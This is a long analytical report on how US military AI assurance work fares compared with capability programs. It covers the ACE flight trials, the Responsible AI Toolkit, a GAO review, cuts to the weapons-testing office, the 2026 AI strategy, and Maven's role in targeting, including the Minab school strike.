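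ACE also produced a kit that lets an agent fly a standard F-16 without changes to the jet's core software. DARPA (2026) announced in July that one of the converted jets was flying under AI control at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida. The conversions are part of VENOM, a joint program with the Air Force. DARPA's follow-on to ACE, Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements (AIR), will use the jets to test several agents together beyond visual range.

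### Where the trust measures and the flight clearance went

SoarTech planned to carry its results into a small-business contract with the Air Force Research Laboratory, according to Halldale's *DARPA Selects SoarTech to Measure Human*. Smith and Schnell's study still had partial funding from ACE. Sometime after the first X-62A flights, the Pentagon asked companies for new ways to evaluate troops' trust in AI, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD issues open call to industry seeking new tools*. The department therefore wanted trust measures, but evidently did not think ACE had already provided what it needed.

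The public announcements of the wingman contracts mention no requirement to measure trust. The closest they come is a rule that the Air Force will pay a supplier's full license fee only if the software suits its operators' needs, which it will judge partly from their feedback. This gives pilots influence over the product, but it measures satisfaction, and a pilot who trusts an agent too much will be satisfied with it until it fails.

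The flight-clearance method is still in use on the X-62A. Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* reports that in April 2026 the Test Pilot School tested improved safety rules that keep an autonomous aircraft within limits set by its user. The method is hard to move to other aircraft because it relied on safety trips built for one research jet and on a pilot ready to take over. The VENOM F-16s keep the pilot, who can turn the agent off with a switch. An uncrewed wingman has no such pilot, so its developers need another way to limit what the agent can do.

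In April 2026, one of General Atomics's prototype wingmen crashed in California shortly after takeoff, and test flights stopped for about six weeks until the program had a software fix. It is unclear whether the autonomy software played any part.

| Output of ACE | Latest known use | Who pays | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents, through Shield AI's Hivemind | Wingmen in formation, reported November 2026 | The wingman program | 4 |
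| Kit for flying standard F-16s | Flights at Eglin, 2026 | Air Force and DARPA | 2 |
| X-62A as an aircraft for testing AI | Infrared intercepts, 2026 | Test Resource Management Center | 2 |
| Flight-clearance method | X-62A tests, April 2026 | Air Force, as part of X-62A testing | 2 |
| Trust measures | Smith and Schnell's study, January 2026 | DARPA, with an Air Force contract planned | 1, or 2 if the contract went ahead |

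Only the capability strand is part of a budgeted program. Its placement at stage 4 depends on Hivemind's descent from ACE, which is clearer for the company than for the code, and the placement could lapse if the Air Force picks another supplier. The program would still have to buy autonomy software, because the wingmen can't do their job without it. The Air Force could drop ACE's trust measures, however, without breaching any publicly known contract.

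### The case for practice and people

A defender of the assurance work could reply that this count measures the wrong thing, because testing is a skill that spreads when the people who have it change jobs. Dan Javorsek managed ACE at DARPA before he led operational testing of the F-35. James Valpiani, who headed the Test Pilot School when the Pentagon announced the dogfights, went on to run AIR at DARPA. Maryann Karlen, his deputy at the time, now heads the school. Kyle Smith, who co-wrote the attention study, works at Edwards Air Force Base, where the X-62A flies. The school also trains the officers who will lead future tests, so it can pass the method on without selling a product.

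The reply is persuasive for the clearance method, since an institution teaches it and there is an aircraft to practice it on, but less so for the trust measures. If test teams had adopted those measures, they would probably record where the supervising pilot looks during wingman trials or how often the pilot overrules the agent. They may do so privately, but no public account of the trials mentions it.

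Shield AI's engineers also took their experience from the X-62A to the wingman program, where a production contract now pays them to keep using it. Test officers have no contract that keeps them on the same work, and may leave for an unrelated post after a few years. Valpiani's time as a program manager ended in July 2026. He had worked for years on how well combat AI would perform and how far anyone could trust it, and that month he said that "many hard questions remain" about both.

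## The Responsible AI Toolkit and the offices meant to apply it

The X-62A flights and the haze tests on drone photographs each produced measurements of a particular system. The CDAO has also tried to provide assurance through a procedure in which a project team answers a set of questions as it builds an AI system and records the answers. A good procedure might prompt a team to test its detector in fog when it otherwise wouldn't. But the team has to follow the procedure, and someone else has to keep it current and check the answers.

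The CDAO released the procedure, called the Responsible AI Toolkit, in November 2023. It builds on five ethical principles that the Pentagon adopted in 2020, under which military AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Governable means that a system can detect unintended consequences and that people can switch it off. In 2022 the department followed the principles with an implementation plan, the Pathway, which has 64 tasks. CDAO's *RAI Toolkit Executive Summary* describes the toolkit as the cornerstone of that plan. The toolkit's sources include worksheets from the Defense Innovation Unit and a risk framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology.

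### What a project team does with it

The toolkit consists of an assessment and a list of tools for carrying it out. The assessment has six steps, whose initials spell SHIELD. The Department of Defense's *What is Responsible AI (RAI)?* explains the steps in general terms, and the table shows how they apply to the drone's vehicle detector.

| Step | What the team does | The fog example |
|---|---|---|
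| Set foundations | List the relevant laws, policies and possible harms, and write each concern down in a short statement | The detector may miss vehicles in fog |
| Hone operationalizations | Turn each concern into something measurable | The share of vehicles missed at a given visibility |
| Improve and innovate | Reduce the problem | Retrain on foggy footage |
| Evaluate status | Measure the result against the target | Test the new version on footage it has not seen |
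| Log for traceability | Check the documentation and share lessons | Record the footage, the scores and the limit |
| Detect via continuous monitoring | Watch for worse performance in use | Repeat the measurement when the unit moves to a new region |

A team can start using the toolkit at any point between the first proposal and operational use, though the department recommends starting early and returning to the questions as the project goes on. Tags show which questions concern the program manager, the developers or the testers, so nobody has to read them all. The team should settle some questions, called "gates", before moving to the next stage. A short version of the toolkit focuses on these.

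The gates have no fixed pass marks. The department leaves each project to define its own measures and thresholds, because the project knows its field best. This is reasonable, since no central office could decide how many missed trucks are too many for every drone, but it also lets the team that wants the detector approved decide what the detector has to achieve. The CDAO planned to add benchmarks for common uses, but in February 2026 it was still describing the toolkit as a minimum viable product, meaning a first version with only the essentials.

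The CDAO's *RAI Tools List* has about 70 entries, nearly all of them open-source software from outside the military. For instance, the department suggests making an object detector governable with software that estimates when its output may be unreliable, such as a check for images unlike the training data. The CDAO offers these tools only as illustrations and endorses none of them, so a team still needs the usual approval before it installs one. The office intended to replace many of them with tools that its own staff would build or buy.

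The CDAO launched a second version of the toolkit, for generative AI, on December 11, 2024. CDAO's *GenAI Toolkit Operationalizes Guidelines & Guardrails Memo* (2024) describes the same structure with new questions and 33 more tools. The most useful addition may be a prescreening guide that helps a team decide whether generative AI suits its need. That question is easier to raise before anyone has signed a contract. Radha Plumb, who then headed the office, presented the toolkit as a way to deploy new capabilities rapidly.

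### Whether anyone has to use it

The department acknowledges that the toolkit is voluntary and has no legal or policy authority of its own. The closest thing to an obligation is in Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons. The updated version requires projects to show that they have plans for staying consistent with the ethical principles and the Pathway. A project could use the toolkit to produce that evidence, but it doesn't have to. The directive covers autonomous weapons, so it might never apply to a detector that only draws boxes around objects for an analyst.

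The department therefore promoted the toolkit mainly as a convenience. A team that had filled it in would already have much of the paperwork for a legal review, or for an authority to operate, the security approval that software needs before it runs on a military network. Johnson and Hanna (2024), in *DAGR, SHIELD, and the DoD Responsible AI Toolkit*, presented assurance itself as the benefit, first for the troops and commanders who would depend on the system.

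The toolkit has been released openly, which puts it at stage 1. The Defense Innovation Unit's worksheets arguably reached stage 2, because the CDAO used its own staff's time to expand them. No public source appears to name a military system that a team assessed with the finished toolkit, and no known program requires it.

By September 2025, the Department of Defense had renamed the Responsible AI Toolkit the "Reliable" AI Toolkit on the toolkit's home page, keeping the initials, but the CDAO's catalog still listed it as "Responsible" in February 2026.

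### GAO's survey of ten AI uses

The best evidence on whether projects follow the principles comes from GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (GAO-27-107837), a review that a Senate committee requested and GAO published on October 14, 2026. GAO surveyed ten parts of the department about one AI use each, and the uses included automatic target recognition and AI agents. The ten were the Army, Navy, Air Force, Space Force, Marine Corps, Special Operations Command, Cyber Command and three agencies that deal with intelligence, mapping and weapons of mass destruction.

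The questions concerned six "tenets" of responsible AI, which the deputy secretary of defense set out in a May 2021 memo to turn the principles into department priorities. In NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, stressed that the tenets had limited force. "It's a memo, right, at the end of the day," she said, and not a department instruction.

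| Question | Answers from the ten |
|---|---|
| Do any of the system's requirements match the tenets? | Four said none did |
| Will anyone continuously monitor its outputs after deployment? | Seven said yes, three did not know |
| Has your office identified risks in operational use? | Six said yes, four said no |
| Does your guidance set up an oversight body? | Nine had set one up or begun to |
| Does your guidance set up oversight activities? | Seven had taken steps |

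The answers in the table come from EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). The answers about oversight bodies and activities also draw on Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026).

The first answer matters most for transition. A program manager has to meet the system's requirements and can treat nearly everything else as advice. If no requirement reflects a tenet, the manager can drop the related assurance work when money runs short without breaking any commitment. Czyz noted that several projects were at an early stage and may not have settled their requirements, which would be a less worrying explanation for some of the four. An official might also have a requirement for accuracy in bad weather and not recognize it as a "tenet".

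The four offices that had found no operational risks seem more worrying than the six that had, though NPR presents the six as a sign of trouble. Every AI system fails under some conditions, and the toolkit's first step is to write those conditions down. An office that knows its detector misses trucks in fog is better placed than one that has never checked for such failures.

Among respondents, oversight bodies were more common than oversight activities. The Marine Corps said that responsible-AI tools were not available on classified systems, and the Air Force said that it could not learn enough about the data or algorithms behind contractors' proprietary models. Black-box methods such as D-RISE can partly get around the Air Force's problem, but they cannot show what a contractor left out of the training data.

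The survey covered ten AI uses, too few to show how common any of this is. The department had counted 378 uses by February 2026, and officials thought the real number was higher, so the survey covered less than 3 percent of the total. It was also conducted from June 12 to August 14, 2025, before the department adopted its current AI strategy.

### A council without a charter and a division without staff

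Since May 2021, the Responsible AI Working Council has been the standing group where the services and agencies share information. It did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. CDAO officials told GAO that other work had taken priority, including the generative AI toolkit and a government-wide effort on AI risk. The generative AI toolkit came out in December 2024, so finishing it can explain only the first weeks of the gap, although the office may have kept revising it.

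Officials from four components told GAO that, during the months when the council was not meeting, they ran into problems that collaboration would have helped with. The Joint Staff had trouble coordinating tasks from the Pathway, and the Air Force struggled to learn from other components' practices while building its own oversight structure. The council has resumed its meetings, but it still has no charter setting out members' responsibilities or how often they meet. Bot Mutiny quotes GAO's warning that the council "is at risk of lapsing again".

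The CDAO's Responsible AI Division has the job of supporting all this work. A 2023 memo authorized ten posts there, including one for an AI ethicist, but the division had filled only three by February 2026. Officials thought it was unlikely to fill the rest while the CDAO was restructuring after its move under the research chief. Three people cannot do much for 378 projects, and they and the council were also meant to supply the military tools that would replace the toolkit's open-source ones. This may help explain why the toolkit remained a first version.

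CDAO records showed 29 of the Pathway's 64 tasks unfinished in April 2026. *Pentagon Pushes Battlefield AI While Oversight Plan Falls Behind Its Own Targets* (2026), an unsigned Bureaucracy Times article, compares this with the department's management plan, which set targets of 56 percent complete in fiscal 2024 and 76 percent in fiscal 2025. With 35 tasks done, or 55 percent, the department had not reached even the first target. According to the article, GAO found that the CDAO counted finished tasks but had no measure of whether responsible AI was being put into practice.

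GAO recommended that the CDAO give the council a charter and deal with the division's staffing needs. The department agreed to both in an email. A GAO representative told NPR that it had done neither by October 22. The Pentagon did not reply when NPR asked for a timeline.

### The testing office loses most of its staff

In the toolkit's fourth step, a team evaluates its own work. Major weapon programs also get an outside evaluation from the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E). Congress created the office in 1983 because lawmakers felt that neither they nor the Pentagon had a clear and independent view of how weapons performed in realistic conditions. JATIC does not include operational testing.

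In late May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the civilian staff of the Pentagon's weapons-testing office from 118 to 30, according to CBS News' *Layoffs loom at Pentagon-funded think tank after Hegseth slashes weapons-testing office*. With 15 uniformed staff and one senior executive, that left 46 people to oversee more than 230 weapon systems, or about five each. Hegseth also ended all contractor support. He called much of the office's work "redundant" and "nonessential" and expected to save over $300 million a year, out of a budget of roughly $377 million.

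The contractor support included the Institute for Defense Analyses, a Pentagon-funded research center that had provided much of the office's technical analysis. Its president, retired general Norton Schwartz, told staff that the Pentagon had ended all of the institute's work for DOT&E and that the institute could not keep its current workforce. At the time of the report, the institute had decided to shrink but had not yet dismissed anyone. The loss could outlast a change of policy, because analysts who can design tests for complicated weapons take years to train and will find other jobs.

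Plumb had also left the CDAO by January 2026, when Hegseth announced Cameron Stanley as its next chief, along with a team drawn partly from private companies. Departures probably hurt the toolkit more than their number suggests. In February 2024, Matthew Johnson was both the toolkit's chief architect and the acting head of responsible AI, so a single resignation could have left the division without its leader and the person who knew the toolkit best. It is unclear how many of the division's seven empty posts belonged to people who left in 2025 and how many the CDAO had never filled.

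### The January 2026 strategy

The Department of War's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026), a six-page memo from Hegseth dated January 9, orders the military to become an "AI-first" force. It starts seven "pace-setting projects", ranging from AI agents for office work to agents that help plan campaigns and carry out strikes. Each project has one accountable leader who reports progress monthly, and the CDAO must measure how fast each one deploys. New commercial models should reach users within 30 days of public release, and the department will treat a vendor's ability to meet that deadline as a primary criterion for buying models.

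In a paragraph on "blockers", Hegseth writes that the department must eliminate blockers to data sharing, authorities to operate, "test and evaluation and certification", contracting and hiring, and "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding". He may want to remove whatever delays a test, such as a long wait for a test range, but the word "other" implies that testing is itself one of the policies that slow experimentation and fielding. His speech at SpaceX three days later did not settle which he meant. According to Lopez, in *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, Hegseth said there that the department now treats barriers to testing, among other things, as operational risks.

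Much therefore depends on a new Barrier Removal Board under the research chief. It meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. The Responsible AI Toolkit contains no requirements to waive. Directive 3000.09 is department policy, so as the memo is written, the board could waive the directive's requirement for plans on ethical principles. The board could not waive operational testing required by law, but the law does not guarantee the testing office enough staff to test thoroughly.

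The strategy also redefines responsible AI. The 2020 principles addressed bias and testing, but Hegseth instead asks for models without "ideological 'tuning'" and without vendors' restrictions on lawful military use. The strategy gave the CDAO 90 days to set benchmarks for a model's objectivity and the acquisition chief 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into contracts for AI services. In his speech, Hegseth defined responsible AI as "objectively truthful AI capabilities", used securely and within the law, and declared the days of "equitable AI" over.

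Defense One (2026) counts responsible AI and ethical considerations among the blockers Hegseth wants removed. But the memo covers them under a separate heading and does not repeal the principles, although it requires the CDAO to bring all existing AI guidance into line. A month later, the CDAO was still citing the principles on its toolkit page. In October, GAO described the old approach as still in force and the new strategy as a clarification of it. A program manager could reasonably conclude that reliability and human control remain official policy but that senior officials will not ask about them.

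### The case for moving faster

Hegseth's central claim is that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The idea behind it is sound, because delays can kill people, as can faulty systems. For example, F-16 pilots died in ground collisions while the fleet waited for Auto GCAS, which is itself a safety technology. Reviewers who count only the harm from fielding a system too early will always favor waiting.

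AI makes this worse because it changes so quickly. If a commercial model is out of date within months, a year-long review will end after the model should have been replaced, and troops will face an enemy with newer software. Annett and Giordano report in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* that Emil Michael, the research chief, has argued that the department had long used too little AI.

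Some of the review work is also duplicated and could be removed. A single tool may need a legal review, a security approval and an ethics assessment, which all require similar documents. When the tool moves to another network, that network's owner may repeat the security approval from the beginning. The strategy calls for "reciprocity", under which one office accepts another's approval. The designers of the Responsible AI Toolkit had noticed the same problem and hoped one set of records could serve several reviews. Hegseth likewise complained that the testing office repeated work and did not support agility.

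Finally, the strategy calls for a different kind of evidence, based on operators' experience with AI tools. Operators would get the tools and give feedback within days, and tools that do not help would lose funding. Users in the field meet conditions that laboratory testers did not anticipate, and JATIC's simulated haze is a poor substitute for the weather where a unit operates. Defenders of the older procedures also have a weak record to cite, since the CDAO never measured whether those procedures improved any system.

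### The case against

Critics can answer that feedback from the field misses the most dangerous errors. When a detector fails to mark a truck hidden in fog, the operator sees an empty road and has nothing to report. A printed patch can hide a truck in the same way, and an enemy would have good reason to save it for an important day. The strategy's measures are usage and mission impact, but a tool can score well on usage because people trust it too much. Catching these errors requires tests that compare the tool's output with the truth.

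They also dispute that the testing office was redundant. A service that wants a weapon has reasons to judge its own tests generously, and Congress set up DOT&E to provide an independent second opinion. Robert Behler, who led the office in the first Trump administration, said that about 30 people could not do its work. He singled out the annual report required by law, whose 2024 edition ran to 498 pages. Roger Wicker, the Republican chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee, said the cuts would amount to a reversal of congressional policy.

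Adoption may also slow if users lose confidence in a new tool and switch it off, as some F-16 pilots did with the ground warnings that came before Auto GCAS. GAO argues that responsible development lets troops adopt AI "quickly and confidently", and the Pathway made the same case in 2022. On this view, weeks of early testing avoid the much longer delay of winning users back after a public failure.

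The new definition of responsible AI also leaves a gap, because a lawful order to strike a tank can still kill a farmer if the detector mistakes his tractor for a tank. Contract language that permits any lawful use does not address that error. Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a law firm's advice to contractors, predicts tension between the new terms and vendors' usual safety guardrails, and suggests that companies may have to consider separate products for the military. Those products would have less civilian use, so there would be less evidence about how they fail.

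Much of the disagreement depends on how visible a system's errors are and whether anyone can undo them. If an AI office assistant drafts a bad memo, its user will often notice and can correct it, so learning from use makes sense. People may discover a targeting agent's mistake only after the strike. The strategy's weakest point is that it sets the same expectations of speed for both kinds of project. Hegseth's memo also gives no estimate of how long testing had delayed any AI system, so it is hard to judge how much time the department could save.

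Automated tests like JATIC's could fit within the 30-day target for new models. They can run in days, and a team that had already prepared its data and thresholds could repeat them for every release. Trials with people, or with the whole system on a mission, usually take more than a month to arrange, so under the target they would either come after deployment or apply to a model that the department had already replaced.

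GAO has suggested that Congress consider directing the department to carry out GAO's earlier recommendations on AI collaboration and the AI workforce, which were still open in May 2026. The Barrier Removal Board could not waive a direction written into law. But the recommendations concern how offices work together and whom they hire, so carrying them out would not require any program to test its system, for example by checking how a detector performs in fog.

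## Maven: how a capability became a program of record

The office that published the Responsible AI Toolkit was taking charge of the Maven Smart System, a targeting system with tens of thousands of users, while the toolkit was still a voluntary first version. The system shows drone video, satellite images, intelligence reports and troop locations on one map. An officer can click on an object there, turn it into a target and see which weapons could strike it. Maven began in 2017 with the narrower job of finding objects in drone footage, as the detector in the fog example does.

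| Step | Who wanted it | Who paid | Who built it | Measure of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Maven, 2017 | Deputy Secretary Robert Work | The Pentagon, $70 million at first | Google, then Palantir | Share of objects identified correctly |
| Scarlet Dragon exercises, from 2020 | The Army's XVIII Airborne Corps | Unclear | Palantir and other technology companies | Time to pass a target to a weapon |
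| Maven Smart System contract, 2024 | Combatant commands, five at first | The Pentagon, up to $480 million over five years | Palantir | Number of users |
| Order to create a program of record, 2026 | Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg | The Pentagon, through a dedicated budget line | Palantir | Users, targets struck and time saved |

The initial $70 million figure comes from the encyclopedia article *Project Maven*, and the contract value comes from DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026).

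### From drone video to a map of the battlefield

Work's founding memo, *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (Department of Defense, 2017), gave a new team three jobs: label data, find computing power, and put object-detection software into existing programs of record in "90-day sprints". The first users would be analysts in the campaign against the Islamic State, who had more drone video than they could watch. The team reported directly to Work every month, starting five days after the memo. Maven therefore had users, programs to join and a powerful sponsor before anyone wrote the software. The memo set no test for the software to pass, though its many recipients included the director of operational testing.

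The team started with six people, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, and focused first on 38 classes of objects, according to the Pentagon's 2017 account. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* reports that a week after combat trials began, the software identified people, vehicles and types of building with about 80 percent accuracy. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing the number of false alarms or the weather, but it did at least measure whether the software was right.

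Google worked on Maven until its employees protested and it gave up the contract. Palantir, a data analytics company, took over and spent the next six years turning Maven into a targeting system, according to an article republished by Palestina Komitee. A project with a weaker sponsor could easily have ended after losing its contractor.

Soldiers drove the next stage of development. *Building the Tech Coalition*, a study from Georgetown University's CSET, credits the XVIII Airborne Corps with developing the Maven Smart System alongside technology companies in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. In the first, in late 2020, an algorithm found an inflatable tank in satellite images and the corps passed its location to a Marine missile unit. The handoff took more than 12 hours, and later exercises cut it to under a minute, according to Republic World's *US Army’s Scarlet Dragon Experiments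 Revolutionize Targeting with Maven Smart System*. Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* describes a more ambitious rate of 1,000 targets an hour. None of these figures measures whether the system can tell a real tank from an inflatable decoy.

General Michael Kurilla, who had commanded the corps, later brought Maven to Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East. The 2024 contract extended access to thousands of users (Albon, 2024, *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*). A year later the Pentagon raised the contract's ceiling, the most it may spend, to nearly $1.3 billion through 2029. The actual cost could be much lower.

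### A program of record, twice

Maven's image-recognition work was already a program of record. The Pentagon gave it to the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) in January 2023, and it gained that status the same year. The Maven Smart System, the platform that displays the resulting detections alongside other data, was not yet a program of record when Feinberg ordered on March 9, 2026 that it become one by the end of September.

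The order would give the platform a budget line and a place in the department's five-year spending plan. In DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026), Emelia Probasco of CSET explains that the status also means the services should organize training and maintenance. But she doubts that Maven would have grown so fast if it had become a program of record earlier, because it benefited from having very little structure. Maven reached operational units before it got its permanent budget. Feinberg could order by memo the long-term funding that, according to Katz, many young defense companies struggle to get.

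The department doesn't appear to have announced that it met the September deadline. The memo promised "clear lines of accountability", but in November the Pentagon would not confirm who was running the program. A source told Vincent that the Army colonel who had directed it no longer held the job. Maven remains at stage 5 despite this, because operational units use it daily.

### The case Stanley made to Congress

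Cameron Stanley, the CDAO's chief, presented Maven to a House subcommittee on May 14, 2026, as proof that the Pentagon's approach to AI works. In his *Written Statement for the Record*, Stanley (2026) reports over 50,000 users and more than 13,000 targets struck in the Iran war, and says the system cut targeting timelines "from days into seconds".

These numbers are less reliable than they look. In the same statement, Stanley says that the time to synchronize targeting in Central Command's region fell from weeks to hours. The two claims presumably concern different parts of the work, but he defines neither. He also reports a fourfold increase in users. But Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, reports that James Mazol, a deputy to the research chief, said in September that Maven had grown from about 50,000 users in January to over 100,000. If both men are right,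 the total barely changed between January and May, so the fourfold increase must start from an earlier date or describe a smaller group.

The team behind Project Maven expected that software could flag objects for analysts who spent sixteen-hour days watching video. It could, but this helped less than expected because analysts still had to move information between eight separate screens and PowerPoint slides. The team therefore sent engineers to work beside the users, study their routines and build tools to fit those routines. Stanley credits the project's success to this change, which he calls "the real breakthrough".

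He has a stake in that account because he led Project Maven himself, and he offers no comparison with a program that had no embedded engineers. But the Scarlet Dragon exercises and the demand since then are consistent with it. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) reports that the system has replaced "six, eight, ten" older ones. About 5,500 Marines used it in a single month last summer, according to *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026), and a license that took effect on October 1 opened it to the whole Marine Corps. Marines now use it to file their situation reports, which suggests that they don't dislike it.

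The figures don't show whether the targets were the right ones. In September Stanley said that US forces struck the 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, said that leaders had confused speed and scale with victory. By July, the head of Central Command had reportedly warned that the target list was mostly exhausted, but the war continued.

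Stanley told Congress that the question was no longer whether the system works. Determining whether it works would require a count of mistaken strikes and a record of which strikes used AI. A military spokesperson said the US military has "no way of knowing" whether it used AI in specific airstrikes, according to Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026). If so, nobody can calculate an error rate for AI-assisted strikes.

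### How accurate it was in bad weather

The best public accuracy figures for Maven come from Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024. Maven correctly identified about 60 percent of objects, compared with 84 percent for human analysts, Air Force Times reports. Its rate fell below 30 percent in bad weather or poor visibility. That lower rate isn't comparable with the analysts' 84 percent, because people also see less in those conditions.

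The Pentagon therefore had the kind of measurement that the fog study was meant to produce. It is not publicly known whether anyone used the figure to limit when units may rely on the software. Human review would help more with false detections than with missed vehicles.

The models have probably improved since then. NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* lists accuracy that meets or exceeds human performance as one of Maven's achievements, but gives no figure or conditions. The 80 percent reported in 2017 doesn't show that Maven got worse, because the two tests may have used different objects, landscapes and definitions of a correct answer.

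### Accreditation and the missing research tools

NGA has done the most visible assurance work on Maven's models. In August 2024 its director announced a pilot program to accredit computer vision models and set a government standard for their robustness and reliability (DefenseScoop, 2024). MeriTalk notes that the agency also oversees the development of Maven's models, so it could apply the standard to them directly.

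Accreditation in this program covers how a team develops and tests its models, according to NGA (2024). This is useful because a team with careless test procedures can't vouch for any of its results. But a unit can't tell from accreditation how many trucks a model will miss in fog. The agency's director, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, described the purpose partly in ethical terms. According to Federal News Network (2024), he told reporters that people who work on the code should understand that "we're staying principled". NGA also created a course on responsible AI for developers and users.

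This year the agency invited companies to put their models through a 90-day accreditation process. Firms that pass could have an advantage when competing for contracts, according to ISS Tracker's *NGA pushes AI adoption as demand grows for always-on intelligence*. That gives companies a commercial reason to produce evidence about their models, which the Responsible AI Toolkit never gave them. However, no public source appears to name a Maven model that has passed or give a score a model must reach.

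There is also no documented use on Maven of the tools from XAI, GARD or Assured Autonomy. Handing them over would not have been difficult, because NRTK, the haze simulator, grew out of research for NGA, and the CDAO has managed both JATIC and the Maven Smart System. Testers may have used the tools on Maven's classified models without disclosing it. Stanley's written statement contains no test results and mentions DARPA only as a partner in a project to simulate battles.

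Even a full set of JATIC's image tests would cover only part of the Maven Smart System, because the platform has also integrated Claude, Anthropic's language model (Manson, 2026, *Pentagon to push AI battlefield integration with focus on Maven*).

Feinberg's order may bring more testing, nine years after the project began. It says program-of-record status will "ensure use of rigorous testing and evaluation standards". But it also lets the under secretary for research and engineering change the timeline of any transition task that would slow delivery to users. The same under secretary takes over the system's security approval from NGA and already oversees the CDAO, which will run the program. One chain of command will therefore be responsible for deploying Maven quickly and for deciding whether it is secure enough. DOT&E could provide an outside check, but it has lost most of its staff.

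### The Minab school strike

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the Iran war, a US strike hit a girls' elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. O'Connor puts the toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children, though other counts differ somewhat. Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the war's first 24 hours, but its exact role in selecting this target is not public.

Press reports mostly blame outdated information for the strike. A Defense Intelligence Agency database still listed the building as military, according to a CNN report cited in an article republished by Palestina Komitee. Satellite images show that by 2016 at the latest it had become a school, separate from the neighboring Revolutionary Guard compound. An analyst noticed changes at the site years before the strike, but others missed the analyst's note and the military's systems did not share data,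 according to a Los Angeles Times report relayed by The Decoder. IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) reports that the Pentagon's internal review also blames reliance on Palantir's system and cuts to the staff who work on preventing civilian harm. Semafor's sources for *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blame people working from outdated information.

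The Pentagon had not released its findings by November 26. As of July, the administration had not directly accepted blame, the Associated Press (2026) reported. In October, Hegseth's advisers reportedly told staff that the report would be withheld until after the November 3 elections, although it had been nearly finished for months (Crust News, *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms*, 2026, citing Bloomberg). Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, Outlook India reported in September. Without the review, outsiders can't check the claims made by the anonymous officials or by Palantir.

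Model-robustness tools do not address outdated intelligence. A model could pass every test with haze or altered images and recognize the building in Minab perfectly while the database still listed it as military. Comparing old and new satellite images might have caught the error, since Semafor reports that they showed new walls and a separate entrance. A rule that blocks any target whose record nobody has checked recently might also have caught it. To find out whether such safeguards work, testers would have to examine the whole targeting process, including the people and databases.

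Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for features that prevent such harm and therefore don't get them. This complicates Stanley's account of why Maven succeeded, because engineers who sit beside targeting staff will build what those staff ask for. A faster system will also deliver an outdated record more quickly.

### What one favored program can't settle

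Maven is a poor basis for judging capability research in general. One deputy secretary founded it, another ordered that it become a program of record, a general brought it to a major command, and a war doubled its number of users. Very few programs of any kind get such help. By contrast, the Joint Fires Network, another targeting capability, was ready for use before any service had budgeted for it.

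Maven did not start as a DARPA program, so it also avoided having to find another organization to adopt it, the step at which most of the assurance tools stalled. A comparison with GARD therefore can't separate the effect of what each program produced from the effects of who sponsored it and where it started. An assurance program that reported monthly to the deputy secretary would make a fairer comparison, but none of the cases here had that arrangement.

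Maven spread to every combatant command even though the Pentagon's own data, public since 2024, showed that it recognized fewer than a third of objects in bad weather. Its spread is a counterexample to an argument safety engineers sometimes make, that commanders won't adopt AI without good evidence that it is reliable.

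## Why assurance research transitions less readily: the explanations tested

Maven spread widely despite weak public evidence of its reliability, while most research on how to produce such evidence got no further than a public release or a follow-on contract. The table places the main outputs of all eight cases on the five-stage scale.

| Case | Output | Receiving organization | Who paid | Stage |
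|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explainable AI | Saliency toolkit | CDAO, through JATIC | DARPA, then the CDAO | 2 |
| Explainable AI | Advice on evaluating explanations | None known | DARPA | 1 |
| GARD | Attack software for testers | CDAO, through JATIC | DARPA, then JATIC | 2 |
| GARD | Defenses | None known | DARPA | 1 at best |
| JATIC | MAITE, DataEval and NRTK | CDAO | CDAO | 2 |
| Auto GCAS | Recovery software | F-16 and F-35 programs | AFRL and Pentagon safety offices, then the Air Force | 5 |
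| Assured Autonomy | Verification tools and monitors | None known | DARPA | 1 |
| Air Combat Evolution | AI pilots, through Hivemind (capability) | Air Force wingman program | DARPA, then the Air Force | 4 |
| Air Combat Evolution | Flight-clearance method | Air Force Test Pilot School | DARPA and the Air Force | 2 |
| Air Combat Evolution | Trust measures | AFRL, if a planned contract went ahead | DARPA | 1 or 2 |
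| Responsible AI Toolkit | Assessment procedure | None known | CDAO | 1 |
| Maven | Targeting system (capability) | Combatant commands and services | The Pentagon | 5 |

Auto GCAS is the only assurance work above stage 2. At least seven explanations for this are plausible, and the cases support some much better than others.

### No user asks for it

Military offices buy what their users ask for, and users ask for capabilities. For example, a unit may request a detector that finds trucks, but not a measurement of how many trucks the detector misses in fog. If this is generally true, assurance research will usually finish without a customer.

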